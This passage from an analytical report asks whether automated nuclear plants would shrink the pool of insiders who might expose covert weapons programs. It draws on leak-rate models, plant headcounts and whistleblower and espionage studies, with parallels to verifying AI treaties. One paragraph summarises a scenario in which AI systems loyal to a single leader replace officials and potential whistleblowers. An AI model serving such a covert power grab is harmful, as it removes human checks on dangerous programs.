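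Portnoy thought willingness would be the hardest condition to establish. Rewards and offers of resettlement are worth little if a hostile government can stop the informant from collecting them. A 1958 poll in six countries had found majorities willing to report secret weapons work, but he noticed that it asked about "someone" making forbidden weapons, so respondents may not have imagined reporting their own government. He suggested ordinary international mail as a safe channel, because the authority could send test letters and treat any that went missing as a sign of cheating.

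The number of workers matters most for the third condition, awareness. Portnoy assumed that "production invariably requires the participation of large numbers of people". He wrote that a small group might test or deploy weapons somewhere remote, but that satellites and seismic instruments were good at detecting those activities. Citizens would therefore be most useful at the production stage, where inspectors could never search every suitable building. An automated plant would undermine this approach because very few people would be there to witness production.

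Portnoy allowed one exception. If a treaty banned all nuclear weapons, "a small cabal of scientists and politicians" might evade it by assembling three or four warheads that fit in suitcases. He did not say where the cabal would get its plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Automation could let a group that small make the material as well.

Portnoy also questioned how many workers on a large project would know what they were contributing to, especially in a society as closed as the Soviet Union. Supporters of citizen reporting had argued that no government could keep every potential informant out of a project like the German V-2 rocket, which had more than 80,000 parts. Portnoy proposed that the authority advertise the signs of a violation in technical journals so that workers would recognize one.

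The last condition, checking, is harder to meet when few people know of a violation. Mistaken citizens, or a government trying to hide a real violation, could swamp the authority with false reports. Portnoy took some comfort from the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 applications since 1953 and rejected about 95 percent of them without asking the accused government to comment. He proposed that a rival power check each report against its own satellites and spies. But the best check on a report about what goes on inside a building may be a second witness, and an automated plant might not have one.

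Similar reasoning now appears in proposals for AI treaties. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and suggested that inspectors could exploit how hard it is for large groups to lie together. They warned that automating AI research could shrink these groups and make the method less effective. They also noted that even without automation, a violator could use a small, vetted and closely watched team.

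Baker and colleagues partly answer Portnoy's worry about uninformed workers. Inspectors could ask employees to compare what they know with what their employer has declared, so a worker might expose a violation without realizing there was one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also recommends interviews and cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. If a plant had a staff of 50, inspectors could question everyone, but they would first have to know that the plant existed.

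### Grimes's formula

None of these writers calculated how quickly the chance of a leak falls as fewer people are involved. The model in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) can be used to do this, although Grimes designed it to show that hoaxes such as a faked moon landing could not have stayed secret. He assumes that the people involved mostly want to keep the secret, that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, ends it, and that outsiders never discover it for themselves.

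Let N be the number of people in on the secret, and p the chance that any one of them leaks it in a given year. The chance that all N stay silent for the year is (1 − p)^N. The yearly hazard, meaning the chance that at least one of them leaks, is therefore

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If N stays constant, the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − exp(−φt)

The original paper also applied this second formula to groups that shrink over time, where it gives impossible results. In one example, the chance that a group of 5,000 had been exposed rose to 38 percent after 29 years and then fell as members died, even though exposure cannot be undone. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed this by adding up the hazard over time, replacing φt with ∫φ dt, so that the chance of exposure never falls. The formula stays the same for a group of constant size.

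Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. The estimates ranged from 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about one chance in 244,000 per person per year, to 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 4,100. The table applies both rates to groups that keep a secret for ten years.

| People in on the secret | Exposed within ten years, low rate | Exposed within ten years, high rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33% | over 99.9% |
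| 500 | 2% | 68% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 11% |

When the chance of exposure is small, it is almost proportional to the number of people. Cutting the group from 10,000 to 50, a factor of 200, reduces the chance by a factor of about 160 at the low rate. At the high rate the chance falls only about ninefold, because a group of 10,000 is almost certain to leak well before the ten years are up.

For 50 people to be as likely to expose a secret as 10,000, each would have to be about 200 times as likely to leak. Each person's yearly chance of leaking would then be about one in 1,200 starting from the low rate, or nearly 5 percent starting from the high rate.

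Grimes considered the possibility that if conspirators were being killed or forced out, the others might panic and become more likely to talk. In one version of his model, p rises as fast as the group shrinks, so the two changes almost cancel in the corrected formula and the hazard stays about the same. Automation removes people more gently, but it can still create resentful former employees. Vanunu, for example, talked after he had lost his job at Dimona. This risk would be greater for a state that automated an existing plant than for one that built an automated plant from the start, which would have fewer workers to dismiss.

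### Where the leak rates come from

The formula's results depend heavily on p, and there is little evidence for its value. For each scandal, Grimes took the number of people involved and the years until exposure, assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by then, and solved for p. That assumption is somewhat arbitrary, because no one can tell from a single case whether its secret came out early or late.

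| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Flawed forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

PRISM and the FBI scandal both lasted six years by this count, so the sixtyfold difference between their leak rates comes entirely from the number of people Grimes assigned to each. The 500 people in the FBI case kept their secret no longer than the 30,000 in PRISM. Three cases are far too few to show that group size does not matter, but they do not support the model's assumption that smaller groups keep secrets longer.

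The headcounts are also deliberately high. For PRISM, Grimes used the whole staff of the National Security Agency, although he thought far fewer people knew about the program. (Edward Snowden, who exposed it, was a contractor and may not have been in the count at all.) For Tuskegee, he used the present-day officer corps of the entire Public Health Service. Large headcounts lower the estimated chance that any one person leaks. Grimes chose them to show that big hoaxes would fail even if people were that good at keeping secrets, but they may also lead the model to understate the chance that a group of 50 would leak.

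In the FBI case, only 28 analysts did the hair comparisons at the center of the scandal. If Grimes had counted only them, p would have been about 0.44 percent a year, and 50 people keeping a secret for ten years would have had an 86 percent chance of exposure. Twenty-eight is probably too few, since the whistleblower revealed problems throughout the laboratory. Still, the model's estimate of that chance ranges from 0.2 percent to 86 percent, depending on which scandal one uses and whom one counts. The rate for those 28 analysts is about 1,000 times Grimes's lowest, so leaking 200 times as readily is not impossible.

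Other biases make the estimate of p too high. All three secrets came out, so the sample, like the list of known nuclear programs, leaves out secrets that never did, and those would imply a lower p. Grimes acknowledged this but thought his generous headcounts more than offset it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives reasons to think that few nuclear programs remain hidden. A state that wants to deter its enemies must reveal its weapons to them, and a change of leadership can expose old secrets. The scandals were also all American, and people under a dictatorship face much harsher punishment for talking.

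Iraq's program provides a rough check on the high rate. At least 10,000 people worked on it, and it lasted about ten years before the Gulf War without a leak that exposed it. A group that size would have had about one chance in 9,000 of keeping the secret that long at the high rate, and about two chances in three at the low rate. The workforce was surely smaller in the early years, but not by enough to make the high rate plausible. South Africa is less informative because its weapons program never employed more than 300 people at once. Even at the high rate, a staff of that size would have had about a 50% chance of keeping the secret for ten years.

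If the low rate is closer to the truth in secretive states, automation would remove less warning than it first appears, because even a conventional program with 500 people would have only a 2 percent chance of leaking in ten years. If people leak at the high rate, automation would remove much more warning in absolute terms, but a program with 50 people would still have an 11 percent chance of leaking.

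### Unequal knowledge and shared silence

Grimes treats everyone in the group as equally informed. He accepts in his 2016 paper that only people who understand a secret should count towards N, which might exclude many of those involved in some political conspiracies. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), he rejects this objection for scientific hoaxes, because other researchers would check the data and find the fraud. That reasoning does not apply to a covert plant, because independent scientists cannot check its work.

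Suppose that only 500 of a plant's 10,000 workers know what it is for. Replacing all but 50 well-informed people would cut the workforce by a factor of 200, but the number who could explain the plant's purpose by only a factor of 10. The other 9,500 could still have reported that a large, heavily guarded site existed. So automation might reduce warnings that a site exists more than warnings about what it makes. The leak rate would need adjusting too, since Grimes's values for p come from headcounts that include many people who knew nothing.

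The formula also assumes that each person decides independently whether to talk. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, uses game theory to explain why people in Britain's National Health Service might not do so. When someone reports a problem, each colleague has a private impression of how serious it is and chooses whether to support the report. Managers then decide whether to believe it, based partly on how many colleagues support it. Supporting a report that managers reject leaves a colleague worse off, and giving evidence exposes a witness's own conduct to scrutiny. In the model, colleagues speak up only if the problem seems serious enough to outweigh these drawbacks. Otherwise they can all stay silent, even if they privately believe the report and have never agreed to suppress it.

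Ercole's model is theoretical, and supporting a colleague's complaint is very different from contacting a foreign government. But workers in a covert program have similar reasons to stay silent, including their own part in the work and fear of the same security police. If those reasons tend to keep them silent together, 10,000 workers provide far fewer than 10,000 independent chances of a leak, and cutting their number reduces outsiders' warning by less than the formula implies. Workers who stay silent for the same reasons can also start talking at the same time, as seems to have happened in Iraq after its defeat in 1991.

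### Sources that an intelligence service picks

The formula describes people who leak unprompted, so it is least suited to agents whom an intelligence service recruits. Chalker claimed a three-quarters success rate with Iranian scientists. Even a tenth of that would be about 300 times Grimes's highest yearly leak rate, though the comparison is loose because Chalker used offers and threats.

Suppose foreign services add 0.03 to the model's yearly hazard by recruiting someone with the right access, regardless of staff size. At Grimes's low rate, the chance of exposure within ten years would then be about 50 percent for 10,000 people and 26 percent for 50, compared with 33 percent and 0.2 percent without recruitment. The 0.03 is invented for illustration, and it might well be lower for a small plant, whose few employees are easier to guard and harder for foreign services to find. But however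 small the staff, the total risk cannot fall below the risk from recruitment.

Despite these objections, the model still supports a limited version of the premise that fewer insiders means less warning. If the people who remain are no more likely to talk than those who left, a smaller group will produce fewer unprompted leaks. How many fewer is unknown, because nobody has measured p for a nuclear program. The model also overstates the value of each leak by assuming that one is always enough, when the prewar report about Tarmiya was not.

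Under the corrected formula, the chance of exposure also depends on when people are counted. Suppose 5,000 people build an imaginary plant over three years and 50 people then run it for seven. At the low rate, the chance of exposure over the ten years is about 6 percent if builders are counted only until they leave, and nearly all of that risk falls during construction. The chance is about 18 percent if former builders are still counted because they remember what they built and could talk. Robots that only ran the finished plant would not reduce either figure by much.

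## How many people nuclear production needs, and how many machines could replace

The effect of automation depends on how many people a state needs without it. Published headcounts for nuclear production range from 66 to 27,000, mainly because they cover different groups. Some include only the people who operate one plant, while others add the people who build it or cover a whole weapons program, including its laboratories and offices.

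### Headcounts from past and present programs

The largest workforces at single sites date from the Second World War. The K-25 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, an early method that centrifuges later replaced. The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building* puts its workforce at 12,000, which matches Kemp's figure. The K-25 History Center's *The War Effort in East Tennessee* reports that employment peaked at just over 25,000 in May 1945, which probably includes construction workers. Another Oak Ridge plant, Y-12, had 22,000 people running its calutrons at its peak, according to the National Park Service. Many were young women just out of high school, because the war had made other workers scarce. The town of Oak Ridge, planned for 13,000 people, held 50,000 by the summer of 1944. The United States was racing to build a bomb, so these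 totals are a poor guide to the smallest workforce that could have done the job.

Dimona was much smaller, with about 2,700 employees when Vanunu worked there. Only about 150 of them worked in the underground plant that separated plutonium. Another 180 workers lost their jobs along with him, more than the separation plant's entire staff, so the site evidently employed many people it could do without.

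The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that Iraq's atomic energy commission and weapons project together employed about 7,000 people at their height in the late 1980s. The commission had only about 2,000 before the government made the weapons project a separate organization, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Petrochemical Project 3 (PC-3)*. Davis and Kay estimate 27,000 for the whole program, almost four times as many, perhaps because they also count builders and factory workers on other payrolls. The Institute for Science and International Security thought there were probably only a few hundred key people. So the number of Iraqis who might have exposed the program varies by a factor of up to about a hundred, depending on whether one counts everyone or only those who understood it best.

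South Africa's staffing figures leave out the separate workforce at the plant that enriched the uranium. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) puts the weapons program's staff at about 400 at its height, compared with the 300 that the National Academies committee reported. The government announced the enrichment plant in 1970 because it decided that too many organizations and individuals knew of the project to keep its existence secret, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. It said the plant was commercial and kept the underlying purpose secret for more than twenty years. The number of people who knew therefore forced a disclosure, although no insider had to go to a newspaper or a foreign government.

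The recent figures for Iran come from the Bushehr power station. World Nuclear News' *Rosatom continuing work for Iran’s Bushehr units 2 and 3* reports that about 2,200 employees of Iranian contractors were back at work on new reactors there in 2026. Power reactors are huge construction projects, so this number can't be used to estimate the staff of the enrichment plants at Natanz or Fordow, but it shows that nuclear construction in Iran still involves many people.

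A modern commercial enrichment plant needs far fewer people once it is running. In June 2026 the European enrichment company Urenco announced a new plant at its New Mexico site that will raise capacity there by nearly 50 percent (Urenco 2026). It expects 300 to 600 jobs at the peak of construction and 70 in long-term operation, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco to build new US enrichment plant capacity*. The site already has managers, guards and technicians, so a stand-alone plant would need more than 70 people.

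### Estimates for a small centrifuge plant

None of these programs shows how few people a state would need to make only enough material for about one bomb a year. Levin, Powers and Von Halle (1964) tried to work that out in *Nth Power Evaluation*, a secret Oak Ridge study that has since been declassified. They estimated the workforce other countries would need to produce highly enriched uranium with centrifuges, starting from American requirements and scaling them up for countries with less industry.

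The table gives their totals for a plant making enough uranium for about one bomb a year. The example countries come from a 1965 summary for the White House, described in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

| Type of country | Builders at peak | Operating staff | Technical staff among the operators |
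|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (Sweden, Japan, West Germany) | 260–860 | 66–309 | 14–21 |
| Some industry (Brazil, India, Israel) | 310–1,040 | 81–374 | 17–26 |
| Little industry (Egypt, Peru, Pakistan) | 360–1,210 | 95–438 | 19–30 |

The lowest figure in each range assumes machines that nobody had developed by 1964. The table omits still higher figures for an early machine that the authors did not consider feasible. All the totals are paper estimates, and an actual program could easily have needed more people to recover from its mistakes.

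Larger plants need fewer people for each bomb. Levin and colleagues estimated that ten times the output would require an operating staff of 247 to 2,285, only about four to five times as many. Urenco's new plant will be far bigger than a state would need for one bomb a year, yet its 70 planned operating jobs are close to the lowest estimate in the table. If a state decided to build a bigger arsenal, the number of potential informants would therefore grow more slowly than its bomb production.

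According to the National Security Archive, staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission found in 1960 that making plutonium in reactors appeared to require more workers and more specialized equipment than enriching uranium with centrifuges. The estimates for centrifuges are therefore closer to a minimum for nuclear production in general.

Fifty years after the Oak Ridge study, Kemp gave what looks like a much lower number in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He wrote that by the 1960s "a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians" could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, and he contrasted this group with the 12,000 people at Oak Ridge. Milan quotes the passage in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025).

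Kemp's estimate counts builders, but the 1964 study gives at least 260 of them. The two figures are consistent if Kemp meant only skilled staff and left out ordinary construction workers. Levin and colleagues put the number of technical builders at 20 to 90, which is about the size of Kemp's group. On that reading, his number is a fair estimate of how many experts a small plant needs, but too low as a count of everyone who would see the plant being built.

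Small groups have developed centrifuges. The National Security Archive cites Kemp's account that a team of no more than 15 people at Union Carbide, the company that ran Oak Ridge, got a set of centrifuges working together within 15 months. The team had a head start because Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist whom the Soviet Union had held after the war, had already reproduced his Soviet work at the University of Virginia with American funding.

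Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He concluded that technology was no longer much of a barrier by the 1980s, but that a state still had to know how to run a research and development program. Libya, and possibly Iraq, had trouble with that. A badly run program can employ thousands of people and still make little progress, so a government could not count on keeping its workforce as small as Kemp estimated.

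### What the centrifuge had already changed

Even so, centrifuges had made most potential insiders unnecessary long before anyone proposed using AI. K-25 had 12,000 workers, and the largest operating staff in the table above is 438, more than 96 percent fewer. This comparison overstates the reduction, because K-25 served a much larger program. But even the highest estimate for the plant with ten times the output, 2,285 people, is about 80 percent below K-25's workforce.

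Robots and AI could replace only the people who are still needed. At Grimes's low leak rate, replacing 12,000 people with 309 cuts the chance of exposure within ten years from about 38 percent to about 1 percent, so further automation could barely lower it. At his high rate, 309 people would still have about an even chance of exposing the program, and automation could lower that chance substantially. Since Iraq's experience fits the low rate better, the centrifuge may already have removed most of the chance of a warning from defectors or insiders.

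The long delays in discovering the Soviet, Chinese and Libyan centrifuge programs are consistent with that view, although small workforces are only one possible reason for them. Another is that centrifuge plants produce fainter signs for satellites to detect. Past programs have also usually employed more people than they needed. If Iraq had replaced most of its operators with robots, it would still have had a large staff of researchers, builders and administrators.

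Automation is therefore most likely to cut the number of insiders sharply in a big, labor-intensive program. In a small centrifuge plant, it might remove a large percentage of them, but that would be a few hundred people at most unless machines also took over construction.

### Where the people are

Uranium production begins with mining, followed by conversion, which turns processed ore into a form that enrichment plants can use. Mines employ many people, but a state can run them openly, and most miners would know nothing about a secret plant. Conversion needs fewer people. Levin and colleagues allowed 27 to 47 for it in the one-bomb plant, and another six to nine to make the finished metal parts. The remaining 33 to 382 operators would run the enrichment.

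Making the equipment can take more people than running it. The American Nuclear Society's *Centrus to expand Oak Ridge facility* reports that Centrus, an American enrichment company, expects to add nearly 430 jobs by expanding its Oak Ridge factory, where it plans to make thousands of centrifuges. A covert program would need fewer machines and might buy some of the parts, as Libya did. That would reduce the workforce at home, but any foreign supplier who understood what the order was for could also inform on the program.

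Construction brings in the most people at one time. In the 1964 estimates for the small plant, builders at the peak outnumber the later operators by about three or four to one. For Urenco's expansion, the ratio is between four and nine to one. Building the small plant would take as much labor as operating it for two to five years, by Levin and colleagues' figures. A plant that ran for decades would eventually use more labor in operation, but much of that labor would come from the same people. Construction workers come and go, so the total number who work on the site is probably higher than the peak.

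Maintenance and security workers are harder to count because the 1964 summary totals do not list repair crews separately and have no line for guards. A secret plant would need both, and a government would probably post more than a few guards at a site it regards as vital. Even the most efficient plant would therefore have more people regularly entering it than the 66 operators at the bottom of the range.

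Most of the people involved in a small plant would therefore be building it or making its equipment. The robots usually imagined in an automated plant would take over operation and repair, which need fewer people.

### What machines do in 2026

Factories were running without people for long periods well before the current generation of AI. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has said that robots at its own plants can build other robots for up to 30 days without supervision, a point it reached in the early 2000s. The company still employs thousands of people to design, install, sell and repair its machines. Fanuc makes a standard product in large numbers, which gives its engineers time to remove the causes of stoppages. A state building its first enrichment plant would have much less practice.

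Nuclear sites have used remote handling for even longer, because spent reactor fuel is too radioactive for workers to approach. Remote handling protects workers but does not necessarily replace them. The separation plant at Dimona, for example, had a control room but still employed about 150 people.

The cleanup of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station shows how much human work a robot can need in difficult conditions. In August 2024 the plant's owner, TEPCO, halted its first attempt to retrieve melted fuel by remote control because workers had put the device's pipes in the wrong order. The device's cameras failed the next month. In November the device brought out a sample weighing less than a gram. An intact plant would be far easier for robots, since engineers could design it around them, but the first delay came from a setup mistake, not from the damage to the reactor.

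Robots and sensors now do some routine security and maintenance work. An undated article on robotics in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes patrol robots that carry cameras around a site at any hour, and sensors that warn of a fault before a machine breaks down. The number of robots in factories and other industrial settings has more than doubled in a decade, according to the article. But in the maintenance it describes, people still decide how to respond to a sensor's warning and usually make the repair.

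AI in plant control is at a similar stage, at least in documented civilian uses. *AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023) surveyed how industry was using AI and what could carry over to producing nuclear material. It found that companies already used AI to detect faults and adjust industrial processes. According to the paper, nuclear producers could adopt such tools if they had enough data from their own machines. AI that makes new scientific discoveries was at an early stage in nuclear research, and few applications were ready for production.

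AI has improved a great deal since September 2023, so that last judgment may no longer hold. The need for data will probably last longer. An established plant has years of records of how its machines behave before they fail, but a new covert plant has none, so skilled people would probably have to run it for some time before a system trained on its records could take over. He and Degtyarev expected AI to raise output, lower costs and improve safety, but did not estimate how many workers it would replace.

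### What companies plan and what forecasters expect

The companies now expanding enrichment still plan to hire people. Urenco and Centrus have access to modern industrial robots and an incentive to save on wages, yet together they expect to create at least 700 construction and manufacturing jobs at their two American projects. This is good evidence that, as of 2026, nobody in the industry is relying on machines to build an enrichment plant.

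Commercial job figures are weaker evidence about what a determined state could do. Companies like to announce jobs, especially when they receive public money. Centrus is drawing on a Tennessee fund for nuclear businesses, and a $900 million award from the Department of Energy supports the expansion of its Ohio plant. Commercial operators also have to satisfy safety regulators and customers, so they may keep people whom a secret program would do without.

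Some forecasts predict much deeper automation, but the technology they describe does not yet run nuclear plants. He and Degtyarev thought that automated discovery could eventually affect every stage of producing nuclear material. If they are right, and Forethought is right that physical work will be automated after cognitive work, a program would for a time have fewer experts, but nearly as many people would see the construction.

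### How many people might stay

People who think automation would remove most staff can point to the 1964 study, in which only 14 to 30 of the operators were technical staff. If machines replaced everyone else, a plant with 66 operators would keep 14, and one with 438 would keep 30. Better sensors could also reduce inspections and repairs, and a secret plant would not need staff to deal with customers or an outside regulator. A government that put secrecy above safety and output might accept shutdowns that a company would consider ruinous.

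The opposing view is that the work hardest to automate is also the work a plant most needs done. According to the article on robotics in Nuclear Engineering International, a breakdown may look nothing like any earlier one, while automated systems work best with consistent data and clear limits. The staff who remain after automation also need enough skill to configure and maintain the new systems, according to the same article. Robots need installation and repair, so some of the operators they replace would come back as technicians.

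During the war in the spring of 2026, the Russian state company Rosatom evacuated almost all of its staff from Bushehr but kept 20 managers and safety operators there to look after basic equipment, despite the danger of air strikes, Nuclear Engineering International reported. This number is a poor guide to how many people a secret plant would need, because those 20 did not run the working reactor by themselves and Rosatom had obligations that a covert operator might ignore. But Rosatom's decision suggests that the owner of expensive nuclear equipment will accept some risk to keep a few experts close to it.

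The argument that nuclear production will still need skilled people is stronger for now, because it is based on how nuclear sites work, whereas a plant with no staff would need robots that can handle unfamiliar faults. But this argument shows only that some people would stay. If a small plant could run with just its technical staff and a few guards, it might need a few dozen people inside instead of a few hundred. No state is known to have built such a plant, but it is a reasonable extrapolation from current practice.

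A completely unstaffed plant would need robots that could diagnose unfamiliar faults, replace broken parts and repair one another without a visit from a technician. Even then, the few hundred people who built the plant would have seen it, unless robots had done that work too. As the permanent staff shrinks, former builders, equipment suppliers and officials make up a larger share of the insiders. The skilled people still on the site would be among those who know the most.

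## Who would still know about an automated plant

Even if a government replaced every operator at a secret plant with machines, many other people would still know something about it. Some would know what the plant makes, while others would know only that a heavily guarded building uses a lot of electricity. The chance of a warning would depend on who these people were and how likely they were to talk.

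### The remaining insiders

Baker and colleagues made a similar list for AI of who would know if a state secretly ran a large data center in breach of a treaty. It included the researchers, the officials who ordered the work, the people who built, maintained and guarded the site, the suppliers of chips and energy, and the staff who handled money and contracts. They thought leaders, builders and maintenance workers might remain even if AI replaced all the engineers.

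Almost everyone on that list has an equivalent at a secret nuclear plant. The table is a rough judgment of who would stay as machines took over more of the work. Each column adds to the one before it.

| Insiders | Machines do routine operation | Machines also do all repairs | Machines also build the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders who order the program | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Scientists and designers | Stay | Stay | Stay, perhaps fewer |
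| Suppliers of robots, software and parts | Increase | Increase | Stay, unless machines make the parts too |
| Construction crews | Stay | Stay | Mostly go |
| Operators | Mostly go | Go | Go |
| Repair staff | Stay | Go | Go |
| Guards | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Officials who handle money and transport | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Families of all these people | Fewer | Fewer | Far fewer |

Suppliers are the only group likely to grow, because an automated plant needs robots and software as well as the usual equipment. A company that sells ordinary robot arms would learn very little, since many other customers buy the same ones. The engineers who adapt the robots to the plant would learn much more, because they have to know what the machines will handle and what could go wrong. A state could train its own engineers to do this work, but they would also be insiders.

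Guards might never enter the building, and a transport official might see only a shipping order. But somebody has to collect the finished plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the people who turn it into weapons know what it is. Hiding the site can require still more people. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that puts a data center under water to hide it from satellites. The state might have to hire one of the few companies that have built one before, and that company's employees could then report it.

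Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how the list of insiders could become much shorter. It argues that even dictators have always depended on other people, but that AI systems loyal to a single leader could replace soldiers, officials and weapons researchers, including any who might blow the whistle. This would require AI that surpasses the best human experts and robots that can fully replace manual laborers. If a government had both, the only insiders might be the leader, a few confidants and their families. The leader would also have to trust the AI not to refuse the work or report it. This scenario is a poor guide to a plant that people still build and supply.

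### Five past sources at an automated plant

Another way to test the effect of automation is to ask whether the jobs of five of the best-known sources from earlier programs would still have existed if those programs had used automated plants.

Mordechai Vanunu probably would not have kept his job if his plant had been automated. He was a technician at Dimona, and Glaser and Miller (2011) note that he worked in several areas there, including those where Israel separated plutonium and enriched lithium to make tritium, a form of hydrogen used in some nuclear weapons. If Israel had cut the separation plant's staff from 150 to 30 at random, he would have had a one in five chance of staying. His chances would have been worse than that because security officers already distrusted him. But he took his photographs before he lost his job, so a government that automates an existing plant could face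 the same danger from workers who see the cuts coming.

Automation would not have eliminated Urs Tinner's job, because he was a supplier. Unless a state could make all its own equipment with machines, it would still have to rely on suppliers like him, some of them in countries where its police have no power.

Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, would have kept his post even if machines had run the whole plant. AI might eventually do much of the scientific work he supervised. But a government spending heavily on a bomb would probably still want a few experts who could check the AI's answers, and those experts would know almost everything about the program.

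Insiders like Hussein Kamel would be the hardest for automation to remove, because he owed his knowledge to his place in Saddam Hussein's family as much as to any technical job. Only something like Forethought's scenario, in which a leader no longer needs deputies, would remove such a source.

The exiled opposition group that publicized Natanz had no jobs there for automation to eliminate, and nobody outside the group has established where its information came from. If the source helped build the plant, automating construction would have removed them, but automating only operation would not have. If a foreign government leaked the information, automation would have mattered only if that government had relied on someone at the site.

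Automating the operation and repair of a plant would clearly remove only one of the five cases. This is some evidence that automation would not end warnings from insiders, but five famous cases are a very small sample. The evidence also looks weaker if we include the Iraqi engineer who revealed the calutrons in 1991, since he is the strongest case of insider warning and machines might well have replaced him.

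### Who speaks, and why

Insiders who know about an automated plant can provide warning only if people in such positions sometimes talk. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) collected evidence on this to help governments design a reporting program for AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common.

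At least 90 percent of these whistleblowers worked for the organization at fault, and roughly 80 percent of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. If nuclear programs are similar, automation would mostly remove the junior workers, who speak up less often. However, an executive's report is more likely to be believed and to become famous, so the sample may exaggerate the difference.

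At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. This suggests that workers who know only one small part of a secret program are less likely to report it, although such workers may report it and never make the lists. Between 20 and 33 percent had taken part in the wrongdoing, so helping to build a bomb would not necessarily keep an insider quiet.

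Beri and Baker judged that at least 87 percent of the whistleblowers had a moral motive. They compared several accounts of each case, because whistleblowers have reason to make themselves look good. At least a third also held a grudge, and 27 percent hoped for financial benefit, though only four used a legal process that could have paid them a reward.

Organizations retaliated against these whistleblowers in 57 to 67 percent of cases, usually through harassment or dismissal. At least four received death threats, including Arnold Gundersen, who had reported on the company Nuclear Energy Services. Yet only four of the 30 tried to remain anonymous, and two were later identified. Beri and Baker warn that famous cases probably include too few anonymous sources, since a named person makes a better news story.

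At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. If that pattern holds for nuclear programs, the risk of exposure would be highest when many people were first learning the secret, as during construction. At a plant with a small, permanent staff, few new people would learn it each year. Grimes's model does not capture this pattern because it gives every insider the same chance of leaking every year. Vanunu is an exception, since he had worked at Dimona for almost nine years when he took his photographs.

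#### What the whistleblower cases leave out

The sample has no cases in which people kept quiet or in which nobody acted on their reports, so it cannot show what share of insiders speak. About three-quarters of the cases are American, and the median organization had roughly 38,000 employees, so the sample is also weak evidence about a staff of 50.

A closed state would differ in other ways. Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside their own organization. That would be pointless if the government had ordered the secret work, and dangerous if the security police were listening. Most also reported things their society already condemned, such as fraud or safety violations, whereas an engineer on a secret bomb program may think the work is patriotic.

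Some nuclear workers have spoken about dangers to themselves rather than about weapons. *Israel Dimona death factory exposed*, by Moss, reports that while Vanunu was still in prison, Israeli television broadcast former Dimona workers' testimony about hazards at the site. This was not strictly an insider warning, because the site was already well known. But a safety complaint could reveal a secret plant, and a plant without workers would produce no such complaints.

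#### How spies differ from whistleblowers

People who secretly help a foreign government tend to have different motives. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses. Among the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 37 percent acted only or mainly for money, 35 percent mainly out of loyalty to another country or cause, and 15 percent mainly because they were disgruntled with their work or employer.

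The two studies overlap because some people count as both whistleblowers and spies. Both include Chelsea Manning, the American soldier who gave secret files to WikiLeaks. Their figures for motives are not strictly comparable, because Beri and Baker counted every motive they could find, while these figures from Herbig cover only each person's main one.

Herbig's data weaken the argument that a small staff would still be vulnerable because an intelligence service needs to recruit only one good source. Of recent American spies, 60 percent volunteered. Family or friends recruited many of the others, and foreign intelligence services recruited only about a quarter of the total. If other countries are similar, most spies are volunteers, and a state with fewer workers will have fewer volunteers.

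However, the data cover only Americans whose spying became public. A skillful foreign service may recruit people who never get caught, and someone in a closed state may find it much harder to walk into an embassy. The CIA sought out many of its Iranian recruits, for example, although at least one says he volunteered. Herbig's figures therefore show that volunteers matter, but not how often a secret nuclear program would produce one.

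### The effects of a small staff

A government can choose 50 people far more carefully than 500, and vetting can also do much more to protect a small program than a large one. As an invented example, suppose that one person in 100 would be willing to help a foreign intelligence service, and that vetting removes half of these people. A staff of 500 would still have a 92 percent chance of including at least one willing source. For a staff of 50, vetting would reduce the chance from about 40 percent to 22 percent.

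A small staff is also easier to watch. Surveillance and tips made up about three-fifths of the publicly reported ways American authorities caught the spies in Herbig's study.

The government could also afford to pay such a group very well. That might stop people from selling secrets, but it would do less to stop those with strong loyalties elsewhere. Privilege doesn't guarantee silence either, since Kamel was one of the most privileged people in Iraq and still fled to Jordan.

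But each person on a small staff knows more. A government can divide the work of 500 people so that most understand only their own task. That would be much harder with 20 technicians who have to deal with any fault in the plant. One of them could probably describe the whole operation, and foreign intelligence services would be willing to spend heavily to reach that person, as the CIA did to reach Iranian scientists.

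A defection would also do more damage if the plant depended on a few experts, because it could both expose the plant and leave nobody able to repair it.

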